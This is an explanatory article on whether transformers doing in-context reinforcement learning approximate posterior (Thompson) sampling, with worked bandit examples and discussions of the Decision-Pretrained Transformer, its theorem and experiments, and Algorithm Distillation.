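# In-context reinforcement learning in transformers as approximate posterior sampling

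## Acting in an unknown environment: histories, beliefs and posterior sampling

A neural network does in-context reinforcement learning when it gets better at a new task while its weights stay fixed. The network receives a growing record of its actions in the task and their results, and it chooses better actions as the record lengthens. Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and researchers train them beforehand on records of agents interacting with many tasks. In conventional reinforcement learning, a program learns one task by changing its weights over a great many trials, and it usually has to train again for the next task.

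A network with fixed weights can still learn, because a fixed rule can map different records of experience to different actions, much as one medical guideline leads doctors to prescribe different drugs for different patients. Researchers dispute which rule the network ends up with. On one account, the rule amounts to posterior sampling, a procedure that a pathologist published in 1933 for choosing between two treatments. The agent judges how plausible each task is given the record, picks one at random in proportion to its plausibility, and takes the action that would be best if that task were the true one. Stating this account exactly requires terms from the study of bandits and decision processes.

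### Bandits, decision processes and regret

A multi-armed bandit is a slot machine (a "one-armed bandit") with several arms, each of which pays out at its own rate. The gambler can learn the rates only by pulling the arms. In the Bernoulli version, which *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses as its standard example, arm k pays 1 with probability θₖ and 0 otherwise, and the rates never change. The arms might be advertisements on a web page, with a click as the payment. Each pull can earn a payment and also gives information about that arm's rate, but the arm with the highest expected payment is often the one the gambler has least left to learn about.

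A Markov decision process (MDP) adds states to the bandit. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution of rewards for each state and action, a distribution of starting states, and a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. In a maze, for example, the state is the agent's square, the actions are moves, and the reward comes at the exit. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) treats the bandit as the special case with one state and one step. A task is a single bandit or MDP, with its own dynamics and rewards, drawn from a distribution of environments.

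A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent that knows the task can act optimally with a policy that depends only on the current state and the time left, but an agent that doesn't know the task can benefit from also using its history, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards so far. For example, remembering which corridors were dead ends helps someone in an unfamiliar maze, even though it doesn't change the maze.

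Regret is the expected reward that an agent loses by not knowing the task from the start. In a bandit whose best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, each pull of an arm with probability 0.7 adds 0.2 to the regret, whether or not that pull is rewarded. Total regret keeps growing at a constant rate if the agent settles on a worse arm, and levels off if it finds the best arm and stays there. In an MDP, the regret for an episode is the expected total reward of the optimal policy minus that of the policy the agent followed.

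### Beliefs as probabilities over tasks

The Bayesian approach to an unknown task is to assign a probability to each candidate task. The prior gives these probabilities before any evidence, and the posterior gives them after the evidence in the history. By Bayes' rule, a task's posterior probability is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that the task would have produced the observed results. Tasks that make those results more likely therefore gain probability relative to the others.

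For arms that give a reward of 0 or 1, the calculation reduces to counting. The usual prior for such an arm is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over the possible success rates between 0 and 1 and has mean a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Each reward of 1 adds one to a, and each reward of 0 adds one to b. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) starts from this uniform prior and notes that the distribution tightens around its mean as a and b grow. The counts are a sufficient statistic, meaning that the posterior depends on nothing else in the history, including the order of the pulls.

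An agent with a posterior still needs a rule for choosing actions. The obvious rule is greedy, which means estimating each arm's rate and pulling the arm with the highest estimate. Russo and colleagues object that a greedy agent treats a rough guess and a well-tested estimate alike. Suppose that three arms have the posteriors Beta(600, 400), Beta(400, 600) and Beta(4, 6), with means of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The agent has good grounds to give up on the second arm, which has had about a thousand trials, but hardly any to give up on the third. The greedy rule pulls neither. Adding random pulls at a fixed rate does not solve this, since half of them go to the second arm, which is almost certainly inferior.

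### Thompson's rule

Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, took up a problem from pathology, where doctors must treat patients before anyone knows which of two treatments is better. He saw no objection to using data, "however meagre, as a guide to action required before more can be collected". His rule is to give each treatment to a fraction of the next patients equal to the probability, given the evidence so far, that it is the better one. Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, restates this rule.

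Thompson justified this rule by symmetry. Let Q = 1 − P. The risk of assigning a patient to treatment 1 when it is the worse one is Q times the share of patients who get it, and the corresponding risk for treatment 2 is P times the share who get that. Setting the shares to P and Q makes both risks equal to PQ. This is a rather weak argument for the rule. With P = 0.75, the total risk is 0.375, whereas giving everyone the treatment more likely to be better would reduce it to 0.25. The greedy choice is therefore better for the next patient alone. A stronger argument for Thompson's rule is that assigning some patients to the other treatment provides information that benefits later patients.

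In its modern form, Thompson sampling, the rule needs no explicit calculation of P. At each step the agent

1. draws one rate for each arm from that arm's posterior,
2. pulls the arm whose drawn rate is highest,
3. observes the result and updates that arm's counts.

The draws come from the agent's posterior, so the probability that an arm's draw is the highest equals the posterior probability that the arm is best. For the three arms above, Russo and colleagues give the resulting shares of pulls as about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The second share belongs to the well-tested inferior arm and the third to the arm that has barely been tested.

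In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a plausible payment *rate* for each arm. A common misreading is that it simulates a *payment*. If it did, then even an agent that knew two arms paid at rates of 0.6 and 0.4 would see the worse arm win outright 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4, the chance that the worse arm pays and the better one does not). That figure would never fall, because payments are random even when the rates are known. The randomness in Thompson sampling comes from the agent's uncertainty about the rates, so it can shrink as the agent learns.

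An example with two arms shows how fast exploration shrinks. If A has given a reward in 6 of 10 pulls and B in 4 of 10, then under uniform priors B still has a probability of about 0.20 of being the better arm. With the same proportions over 100 pulls each, the probability is about 0.002. The agent needs no schedule for reducing exploration, because its draws for B exceed its draws for A less and less often. If the arms are equally good, the agent may keep switching indefinitely, but it loses no expected reward by doing so. Exploration should fade only if the task stays the same. Russo and colleagues point out that an agent should never stop exploring when the reward rates drift over time, and they have it discount or discard old observations so that its posterior cannot become too narrow.

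*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) states that, with K arms and T pulls, the expected regret of Thompson sampling with beta priors is at most of order √(KT ln T). The expected regret per pull therefore falls towards zero as T grows.

### Two arms, worked through

An agent has two arms with unknown reward rates and starts with a uniform prior on each. It has pulled arm A twice and got a reward both times, and it hasn't tried arm B. Its posterior for A's rate is Beta(3, 1), with mean 0.75, and for B's it is still Beta(1, 1), with mean 0.5.

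If A's rate were a known number x, B's rate, which is uniform, would exceed it with probability 1 − x. Averaging this over what A's rate might be gives the probability that B is better, which is 1 minus A's mean, or 0.25. Thompson sampling therefore pulls B a quarter of the time. A greedy agent never pulls B on this history, because A's mean of 0.75 is higher than B's mean of 0.5.

Now suppose the next pull goes to A and fails. A's posterior becomes Beta(3, 2), its mean drops to 0.6, and the probability that B is better rises to 0.4. The greedy agent still pulls A every time.

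Thompson had a way to get these figures without calculus. He bent the lid of a cardboard box into a triangular tray, filled it with ball bearings, some of them dulled in copper sulphate, and shuffled them into a line. Bright balls stand for treatment A and dull balls for B, and each treatment gets one ball more than the number of times it has been tried. The balls are counted from the left, and the treatment chosen is the first whose count exceeds its number of failures. In the example, A has three bright balls, B has one dull ball, and neither has failed, so A is chosen if the leftmost ball is bright, which has probability 3/4. After A's failure there are four bright balls, and A is chosen if at least two of them come before the dull one. The dull ball must then lie in one of the last three of five places, which has probability 3/5.

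The same method covers the other ways in which the record might continue:

| History | A's posterior | B's posterior | Probability that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pulls yet | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 |
| A pays, A pays | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.25 |
| A pays, A pays, A fails | Beta(3, 2) | Beta(1, 1) | 0.40 |
| A pays, A pays, B fails | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(1, 2) | 0.10 |
| A pays, A pays, B pays | Beta(3, 1) | Beta(2, 1) | 0.40 |

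One failed pull of B cuts its share from 0.25 to 0.10. Evidence about A alone lowers B's share more slowly, because A would have to pay at least six more times to bring it down as far. If A had instead paid 70 times in 100 pulls while B remained untried, B's share would be 31/102, or about 0.30, since an untried arm might well beat 0.7.

The greedy agent leaves A only if A's failures outnumber its successes, assuming it breaks ties in A's favour. If A's true success rate is 0.7, the chance that the agent ever leaves, starting from two successes, is (3/7)³, or about 8 per cent. The other 92 per cent of the time it stays with A for good, even if B's rate is 0.9. Russo and colleagues saw the same problem when they simulated both algorithms ten thousand times, for a thousand steps each, on three arms with rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The greedy agent often got stuck on an inferior arm after early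 luck, while Thompson sampling was pulling the best arm by the end of the great majority of runs.

### From single pulls to whole episodes

An agent in a maze needs a whole sequence of moves to find out whether the left-hand passage leads anywhere. If it switched plans at random on every square, it would wander near the entrance. Strens (2000) proposed sampling once per episode and keeping that sample throughout, and *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) supplied the theory. At the start of each episode, the algorithm, PSRL (posterior sampling for reinforcement learning), updates its posterior over MDPs with the history so far and draws one complete MDP from it. It then computes the optimal policy for that MDP and follows it until the episode ends. PSRL therefore chooses each policy with probability equal to the posterior probability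 that it is optimal, which is Thompson's rule applied to policies instead of treatments.

Strens had called PSRL "Bayesian dynamic programming". *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) explains that the name changed to distinguish PSRL from the Bayes-optimal policy, which also accounts in advance for what the agent will learn from each action. The paper also describes how PSRL handles an environment that never resets, by dividing the stream of experience into artificial episodes and following one policy throughout each.

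The proof that PSRL learns relies on the fact that, given the history, the true task and the sampled task have the same probability distribution. This holds because the agent samples from the posterior, which is the distribution of the true task given the history. Regret compares the policy in use with the best policy for the true task, and the agent does not know what that best policy would earn. But the best attainable reward is the same on average in both tasks, so expected regret equals the expected gap between what the policy in use would earn in the sampled task and what it earns in the true one.

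The two arms illustrate this. When A has given a reward twice and B is untried, the winning draw averages 0.8 for either arm. Arm A's expected reward is 0.75, so a draw that favours A overshoots by 0.05 on average, and this happens three quarters of the time. Arm B's expected reward is 0.5, so a draw that favours B overshoots by 0.3 on average, a quarter of the time. The average overshoot is therefore 0.1125, which is also the expected regret of the pull. A greedy agent's expected regret on the same pull is only 0.05, but it keeps incurring expected regret as long as B may be better and it gathers no evidence about B. The sampling agent's expected regret is highest when it has overestimated the arm it is about to pull, and pulling that arm gives it evidence to correct the estimate.

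Osband and colleagues derived from this a bound on expected regret of order τS√(AT log(SAT)), where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, τ is the episode length and T is the total number of steps. In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, Osband and Van Roy (2016) later reduced the dependence on the number of states from S to √S, up to logarithmic factors. With a hundred states, that makes the bound ten times smaller. Both results average over tasks drawn from the agent's prior. The 2013 bound holds for any prior, provided the true task is drawn from it, so it does not cover an agent whose prior rules out the true task.

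### A fixed network with a growing context

Hand-written posterior sampling stores its counts or its posterior explicitly, whereas a transformer has no component labelled as either. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for bandits. The context, the part of a history that the network receives as input, is a sequence of action–reward pairs. The network turns each pair into a list of numbers and adds a mark for its position in the sequence. Each of several layers then combines the numbers at every position with those at earlier positions, in proportions that depend on their content, and transforms the result. A final step converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for each action. The agent samples an action, the environment returns a reward, the new pair joins the context, and the network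 runs again with the same weights. When the context is empty, the output gives the network's action probabilities before it has any evidence. The network as a whole maps histories to action probabilities, as Thompson sampling does.

Such a map does not determine whether an agent that acts differently after different histories has learned something or values the histories differently. The same two orders, fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday, could come from a diner who found out that the kitchen cooks fish badly or from one who enjoyed the fish but likes variety.

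The belief reading explains history-dependent behaviour by a fixed aim and changing beliefs about the task. On this reading, the agent that raises B's share from 0.25 to 0.40 after A fails wants payments as much as before, but has a lower estimate of A's success rate. Russo and colleagues build this division into their notation, where a known reward function represents the agent's preferences and never changes, while the distribution over θ shifts with each observation. The preference reading explains the same behaviour by values placed on whole histories. The agent then needs no opinion about A's rate, because it ranks a pull of B higher after A has failed. Values over whole histories are flexible enough to fit a great many patterns of choice. The belief reading is the natural one for a hand-written Thompson sampler, because the programmer wrote the counts and the aim as separate parts.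 Nobody wrote such parts into a transformer, so much depends on how training has shaped its map from histories to actions.

There are three main accounts of in-context reinforcement learning in transformers. Lee and colleagues hold that their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict each task's optimal action from a context of interactions, in effect performs posterior sampling. The second account, based on Algorithm Distillation (AD), is that a transformer trained to predict the next action in a reinforcement-learning algorithm's recorded learning histories copies that algorithm's way of improving. The third is that training for total reward across many tasks pushes a network towards the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected total reward under the prior.

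## First view: a transformer trained on optimal actions samples from a posterior

A network that must guess the best action in a task it cannot identify does best by spreading its probability over several actions. The ideal probabilities are the ones with which a posterior sampler chooses those actions. Lee and colleagues trained their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) only to make such guesses. Its training did not reward exploration, yet in new bandit problems DPT explored about as well as algorithms designed to explore.

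### Training and using DPT

To make one training example, the researchers

1. draw a task from a distribution of tasks,
2. collect a context D from it, which is a set of records, each giving a state, an action, the next state and the reward,
3. draw a query state s, independently of the context,
4. label s with a*, the action that an optimal policy for this task takes there.

The context may come from random actions, a learning algorithm or an expert, but the label requires knowing the optimal action in every training task. This is easy in a simulated bandit, because the researchers set each arm's average reward.

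The network receives s and D, but not the identity of the task, and outputs a probability M(a | s, D) for each action a. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −log M(a* | s, D). The loss is 0 if the network gives the labelled action a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gives it 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives it 0.01. Each example contributes a loss for every prefix of its context, from the first record alone to the whole set, so the network is trained to predict from little evidence as well as from a lot.

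After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network can be used in two ways. Offline, it receives a ready-made context and takes the most probable action in each state. Online, the context starts empty, and the network samples each action from its output probabilities. The new records are added to the context at the end of each episode, which in a bandit means after every pull.

### Why the loss leads to posterior probabilities

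Consider all the training examples that share one context D and one query state s. They come from different tasks, so their labels differ. Let q(a) be the share of them with label a, and let p(a) be the network's output. The average loss over these examples is

−Σ q(a) log p(a) = −Σ q(a) log q(a) + Σ q(a) log [q(a)/p(a)].

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from q, which is never negative and equals zero only when p = q. The loss is therefore lowest when the network outputs the label shares.

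These shares are posterior probabilities. Each task enters the training data as often as the prior dictates, and it yields the context D as often as its own dynamics and rewards make D likely. Among the examples with context D, a task's frequency is therefore proportional to its prior probability times the probability that it would produce D, which is Bayes' rule. Adding up the tasks in which a is the optimal action gives

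q(a) = Σ P(task | D) × π*(a | s, task),

where π* is the task's optimal policy. So q(a) is the posterior probability that a is optimal.

In the two-arm example from the previous section, suppose that researchers draw 1,200 bandits with uniformly distributed reward rates and pull arm A twice in each. A gives a reward both times in about 400 of them, since the average of x² for a uniform x is 1/3. In about 300 of the 1,200, A gives two rewards and is also the better arm, since the average of x³ is 1/4. When the context shows two rewards from A, the label is therefore A about 300 times and B about 100 times, so the ideal output is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The average loss at that output is 0.56, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Giving A a probability of 0.95 raises the average loss to 0.79, because the loss is very large whenever the label is B.

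In a bandit, sampling from the ideal output is Thompson sampling. On the same history, Thompson sampling pulls B a quarter of the time, and so does a network that samples its next pull from the ideal output, although the network has never drawn a reward rate or been given a beta distribution.

Whether the network explores depends on the loss function. If training only counted wrong guesses, the network would learn to answer A every time in this context, because that is right in 75 per cent of cases, while answering A three times in four is right in only 62.5 per cent. It would then never try B on this history. Cross-entropy instead trains the network to output probabilities that reflect its uncertainty, and sampling from them produces exploration.

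The offline rule discards part of this information and can make a strange choice as a result. Suppose that one of five arms has a well-established average reward of 0.6 and that the other four are untried, with averages uniform between 0 and 1. The known arm is best only if all four others fall below 0.6, which has probability 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Each untried arm is best with probability 0.22. An ideal DPT used offline would therefore pick an untried arm, whose expected reward is 0.5, over the arm known to average 0.6. Such cases are plausible, since about one in ten of the bandit contexts that Lee and colleagues generated contained pulls of only one arm.

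### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

In tasks with several steps, posterior sampling keeps to one sampled task for a whole episode, but DPT samples each action separately from M(a | s, D), which amounts to drawing a new task at each step. An agent in the fifth row of an unexplored ten-row room has about equal reason to look for the goal above and below, so DPT may go up on one move and down on the next.

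For their theorem, Lee and colleagues change the training to remove this difference. They add to each input a list of further states, each paired with the task's optimal action in that state. During an episode, the network's own earlier states and actions replace this list, so it continues to act as if one task had been chosen from the start.

Theorem 1 states that DPT with this change produces states and actions in the next episode with exactly the same probability distribution as posterior sampling. This holds for any current task and any context D, provided the sampler's prior is the training distribution of tasks. The proof is by induction on the steps of the episode. At the first step, both methods weight each task's optimal action by the same posterior. Each action then shifts both methods' weights by the same amount towards the tasks in which that action is optimal, so if the methods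 agree up to one step, they also agree at the next.

The theorem is about the network's behaviour, so a network that went straight from the context to the right action probabilities would satisfy it, even if it contained no list of tasks and their probabilities. Lee and colleagues see a practical advantage in this, because computing a posterior over whole decision processes is usually intractable, and DPT learns the resulting distribution over actions without that computation.

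Lee and colleagues did not use the changed training in their experiments on decision processes. They call the version they ran a "practically convenient approximation" and add that the changed version would leave some undesirable design choices open. In bandits the two versions are identical, because an episode has no earlier moves to list. Theorem 1 therefore applies to the DPT in the bandit experiments, if its assumptions hold, but it is only a possible explanation for the DPT in the maze experiments.

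Its main assumption is that the network fits the training distribution exactly, so that M(a | s, D) equals the posterior probability for every possible input. It also requires that the actions in the training contexts depend only on what their source had observed. To support the assumption of an exact fit, Lee and colleagues cite a standard result on maximum-likelihood estimation. If the network can represent a finite set F of functions and is trained on N examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected squared error of the best-fitting function is at most 8 log(|F|/δ)/N, which tends to zero as N grows.

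This gives only partial support. The result assumes that F contains the correct function and that training finds the best-fitting function, and gradient descent guarantees neither. The error is also averaged over the contexts seen in training, whereas online DPT builds its own contexts, which can be of a kind that was rare in the training data. An error of ten percentage points on one context in a thousand hardly changes the average, but it matters to an agent that meets that context repeatedly. Chen and colleagues, who test the claim directly, regard a sufficiently expressive network and unlimited data as idealisations that may not hold in practice.

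### What the theorem implies for regret

If DPT behaves like posterior sampling, it inherits the regret bounds that others have proved for posterior sampling. The first corollary that Lee and colleagues draw concerns finite decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Over K episodes, DPT's expected regret is at most of order

C H^(3/2) S √(AK),

up to logarithmic factors. Apart from C, this is the 2013 bound by Osband and colleagues in other symbols. The factor C allows for a mismatch between training and use. It is the largest ratio of any task's probability at test time to its probability in training. A network that trained on a hundred equally likely goals and then met only twenty of them, again equally likely, would have C = 5. The reasoning is simply that no task can count more than C times as heavily in the average regret as it did before. If a task that never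 occurs in training can turn up at test time, no finite C exists and the corollary gives no guarantee.

The bound is also very loose for tasks as small as those in the experiments. The maze task described below has 100 squares, 5 actions and 100 steps per episode. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on regret over 40 episodes is about 1.4 million, but the actual regret cannot exceed 4,000 because the reward per step is at most 1. The bound would fall below the maximum possible regret only after about five million episodes. It does establish that regret per episode tends to zero as the number of episodes grows.

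The second corollary predicts that DPT can outperform the algorithm that collected its training data. It concerns linear bandits, in which each arm has a fixed list of d features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Only the weights differ between tasks, so pulling one arm also gives information about others. If two arms have opposite features, for example, a high reward from one is evidence that the other has a low average reward. Ordinary Thompson sampling treats the arms as unrelated, and its regret bound over K steps is of order √(|A|K), where |A| is the number of arms. For an ideal DPT, the bound is of order d√K.

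DPT gains this advantage even when ordinary Thompson sampling supplies all the contexts. The labels are the best arms of linear tasks, so the label shares are posterior probabilities over linear tasks, regardless of the source algorithm's assumptions. With two features and a thousand arms, the factor in front of √K is 2 for DPT and about 32 for ordinary Thompson sampling. With the ten arms used in the experiment, the factors are 2 and about 3.2.

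### Bandit experiments

In the basic test, Lee and colleagues used bandits with five arms. They drew each arm's average reward uniformly between 0 and 1, and individual rewards were normally distributed around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. They trained a small four-layer network on 100,000 examples with contexts of up to 500 pulls. They shuffled the records of the pulls and left out positional encodings, because the order of the pulls carries no information about the arms.

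They then ran DPT on 200 new bandits from the same distribution, for 500 pulls each, against three rules:

- the empirical-mean rule, which is greedy once it has tried each arm,
- UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus of √(1/n) to the average of an arm with n pulls and takes the highest sum,
- Thompson sampling with normal distributions for the prior and the rewards.

DPT's cumulative regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling. Offline, with contexts like those it had trained on, DPT again matched Thompson sampling. It clearly beat the empirical-mean rule, and it also beat a pessimistic rule that subtracts UCB's bonus instead of adding it.

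These results fit the posterior-sampling account, and they are impressive for a network whose training never scored it on a sequence of its own choices. But UCB's regret was close to that of Thompson sampling, even though UCB uses no prior and, apart from ties, always makes the same choice given the same history. We therefore can't tell from DPT's regret whether it resembles Thompson sampling, UCB or a third rule that performs equally well. To find out, we would need to compare action probabilities history by history.

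The experiment with linear bandits is stronger evidence because it tests a prediction that would fail if DPT only copied the source algorithm. The bandits had ten arms with two features each. Lee and colleagues generated a million training contexts by running ordinary Thompson sampling, which does not use the features, for 200 steps. They compared DPT with LinUCB, a version of UCB that does use them. DPT never received the features, but over 200 new tasks its regret was close to LinUCB's and well below that of the Thompson sampler that generated its data. It had evidently learned from the labels how the arms were related.

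### Dark Room and Miniworld

Dark Room is a 10-by-10 grid with a hidden goal square. The agent sees only its own position, can move in four directions or stay, and gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. An episode lasts 100 steps. Lee and colleagues used 80 squares as goals in training and held out the other 20. Their training contexts came from random walks, and the labels were actions that moved the agent first up or down to the goal's row and then along it.

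In the offline test, DPT received only the record of one random walk in a room with a held-out goal. These walks had an average return of 1.1, while DPT averaged 61.5. An agent that walked straight to a goal at an average distance from the starting corner would collect about 90. When the random walk had touched the goal, DPT took a direct path to it, as a posterior sampler would, since one reward identifies the task. A walk that missed the goal rules out only the squares it crossed, so we should expect any agent to average somewhat less than 90. When the context came from an expert instead, DPT was nearly optimal.

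DPT went to the 20 goals that weren't in its training set, which doesn't fit a literal reading of the theory. A posterior sampler whose prior covered only the 80 training goals would assign probability zero to each of the others, regardless of the evidence. The network must have generalised from the 80 goals to something like "a goal may be on any square", which is sensible but doesn't follow from Theorem 1. If DPT samples from a posterior in Dark Room, its prior is a smoothed version of the training distribution that the network learned.

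The online experiment compared DPT with Algorithm Distillation (AD), RL² and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). RL² trains a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to maximise its total reward. PPO, a widely used algorithm for learning a single task, started each task from scratch. Over 40 episodes in rooms with held-out goals, DPT solved the tasks faster than AD on average and reached a higher final return than RL², while PPO made no significant progress. The comparison with RL² is a little uneven, because RL² was trained to adapt within four episodes and its reported score is its return after those four.

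Lee and colleagues also varied the room's dynamics. They fixed the goal in a corner and shuffled the effects of the five actions, so that "left" might move the agent up. Given a context of 100 steps, DPT inferred the correct actions for all 20 held-out shufflings and matched the optimal return of 83.

Miniworld replaces the grid position with images. The agent stands in a three-dimensional room with a box of a different colour in each corner, and receives 25-by-25-pixel images and the direction it is facing. It gets a reward only when it is near the box of the target colour. DPT found the target from both random and expert contexts, and it learned faster online than AD and RL². The experiment shows that DPT can work with images, but it doesn't test DPT on new tasks, because Miniworld has only four tasks, one per colour, and all four occurred in training.

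The method's most obvious practical weakness is that it needs optimal labels, which requires having already solved the training tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore ran PPO for 1,000 episodes in each of the 80 training rooms, took the contexts from its records, and used the actions of the learned policies as labels. The resulting DPT performed about as well as the original and better than AD. A version trained on random contexts with PPO's labels was marginally worse in some settings.

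With this substitution, the label shares that an ideal network predicts give the posterior probability that *PPO's policy* would take each action, by the derivation above. This matches posterior sampling if PPO has solved every training task, but not otherwise. The same experiment is the cleanest comparison of DPT with AD, because both methods trained on the same data and differed in what they learned to predict.

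In Dark Room, changing the number of layers, attention heads or embedding dimensions made little difference to performance, but performance fell when the researchers cut the training set to a tenth, about 10,000 examples. This is at least consistent with the theorem's reliance on an exact fit, because a network trained on fewer examples estimates the label shares less accurately.

### Later methods built on the claim

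Most later work on DPT accepts its equivalence with posterior sampling and gives it as a reason to adopt or extend the method. In the largest extension, *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a 928-million-parameter network on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving, and heating and cooling. They chose DPT partly because it can approximate posterior sampling.

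Polubarov and colleagues study tasks with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so their network cannot output a separate probability for each action. Predicting a single value by least squares can fail badly because it averages the plausible optimal actions. If the car ahead must be passed on the left in half of the plausible tasks and on the right in the other half, the average action is to drive into the car. Earlier versions of DPT for continuous actions used a normal distribution, which cannot represent two separate peaks. Polubarov and colleagues instead use flow matching, which trains the network to move a random starting point step by step to the labelled action. Different starting points lead to different plausible actions, and ideally these occur as often as they do among the labels. In this sense, the method can still be interpreted as posterior sampling.

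On 46 tasks outside the training set, with demonstrations of up to 2,500 steps as context, the network reached 102 per cent of the demonstrator's score in the driving domain, 92 and 78 per cent in two domains of building control, and 100 per cent in a set of standard control problems. Random play scores zero on this scale. When the network started without context on the training tasks, its returns rose over successive episodes in most domains. These results are evidence that DPT's training method scales, but not that the network samples from a posterior, because a network that recognised the kind of task and imitated the demonstrator would earn the same returns.

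*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) removed rewards from the context. In one setting, the network receives pairs of actions labelled with which one is preferable. In the other, it receives pairs of whole trajectories. The researchers describe the posterior-sampling interpretation as rigorously proved. In their account, the transformer forms a posterior over tasks, samples a task, and follows that task's optimal policy. They use this to explain why supervised training works, and their experiments measure returns.

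Whether the interpretation applies depends on the method. The simplest of their methods keeps DPT's optimal labels and loss and changes only the context. The derivation holds unchanged, since label shares are posterior probabilities whether the evidence consists of rewards or comparisons. In-Context Preference Optimization (ICPO) has no optimal labels and instead trains the network to give the preferred action of each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Its ideal output therefore reflects how strongly each action is preferred rather than the probability that the action is optimal. Two almost equally good actions would get almost equal probabilities under ICPO, even if the context left no doubt about which was better.

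In Dark Room, the original DPT with full rewards did best, though the preference-based methods matched it when the context was high quality. In Meta-World, where a simulated robot arm must reach a target point, ICPO consistently beat both methods with optimal labels. Dong and colleagues suggest that single action labels are less informative in continuous control. They do not discuss what the result implies for posterior sampling. ICPO earned the highest returns in Meta-World even though it is the method we have least reason to regard as posterior sampling, so high returns are poor evidence that a network is sampling from a posterior.

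When the feedback covers whole trajectories, Dong and colleagues first estimate a reward for each step. They then train with the Decision Importance Transformer, which is designed for records of mediocre play and described in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026). *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) also does not use optimal labels. It describes DPT as posterior sampling over tasks, but labels each state with the action of the policy that a learning algorithm converged to. The ideal network would then sample from what that policy might do, good or bad, as with PPO's labels in Dark Room.

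*In-Context Curiosity* (2025) adds a second network to DPT in bandits to encourage exploration. This network predicts rewards from the history, and DPT receives the prediction as an extra input at each round. An ideal DPT would gain nothing from this, because the prediction is computed from a history it already has and so cannot change the posterior probability that an arm is best. Any benefit must come from differences between a trained DPT and the ideal one.

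## Second view: a transformer trained on learning histories copies the algorithm that produced them

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer is trained to predict optimal actions. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, had earlier trained a transformer to predict the next action of a learning algorithm that was still learning the task. On the second view, a network trained this way reproduces the learning algorithm, so it explores by posterior sampling only if that algorithm does. A network trained on UCB histories favours arms with few pulls, and one trained on greedy histories gets stuck on inferior arms as often as the greedy algorithm does.

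### Training on learning histories

A learning algorithm uses its history and some random numbers to compute any weights, counts or value estimates it stores. A network with fixed weights would therefore learn as the algorithm does if it mapped the same histories to the same action probabilities.

In Algorithm Distillation (AD), the researchers

1. draw a task from the training distribution,
2. run the source algorithm on it from scratch until it has learned an optimal policy, and save every observation, action and reward in order,
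3. repeat this for many tasks,
4. cut random stretches from the saved histories and train a transformer to predict each action from what precedes it in the stretch.

The loss is

−Σₙ Σₜ log M(aₜ | hₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where n runs over the tasks and t over the steps, aₜ is the action that the source took, hₜ₋₁ is the history before that step and oₜ is the current observation. This is the cross-entropy loss that DPT uses, with a different label. In a new task, the network builds up its own context, as DPT does online, and the oldest steps drop out once the context is full.

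The stretches must span several episodes, because a policy barely changes within one. A network given only part of an episode can predict well by inferring the source's current policy and continuing it. Over several episodes the source improves, so the network must predict that improvement to predict the source's actions accurately. Laskin and colleagues attribute the absence of in-context reinforcement learning in earlier transformers to short contexts. The Decision Transformer, for example, used contexts of 10 to 17 steps for Atari games that last hundreds or thousands of steps.

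### Results in dark rooms and a water maze

Laskin and colleagues tested AD in environments where the agent can find the goal only by trial and error. Dark Room is a 9 × 9 grid with 20-step episodes. A harder version uses a 17 × 17 grid and rewards the agent only once per episode. In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which gives 81 × 81 = 6,561 possible tasks. In Watermaze, the agent sees colour images of a three-dimensional pool and must find a hidden platform.

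The 2,000 learning histories for the Dark environments came from A3C, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent, called actors, gather experience in parallel for one shared network. There were 100 actors. The 4,000 histories for Watermaze came from DQN with 16 actors. DQN learns the value of each action.

AD improved from episode to episode in all four environments. After a billion steps of interaction, RL², which trains a network on its total reward, served as an approximate upper limit. AD reached the same final return as RL² in the Dark environments and came within 13 per cent of it in Watermaze. The source algorithms ended with slightly higher returns than AD but needed separate weights for each task.

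A baseline called Expert Distillation shows that the learning progress in the data matters. It used the same kind of network and the same long contexts, but trained only on records of experts. In both versions of Dark Room and in Watermaze, its performance stayed flat or fell. An expert walks straight to the goal, so its records gave the network no examples of how to search when it did not know where the goal was. Expert Distillation improved slightly in Key-to-Door, where the agent starts each episode on a random square and sometimes lands near the key. DPT also trains on optimal actions, but it still explores because its contexts can come from random walks or from algorithms that are still learning.

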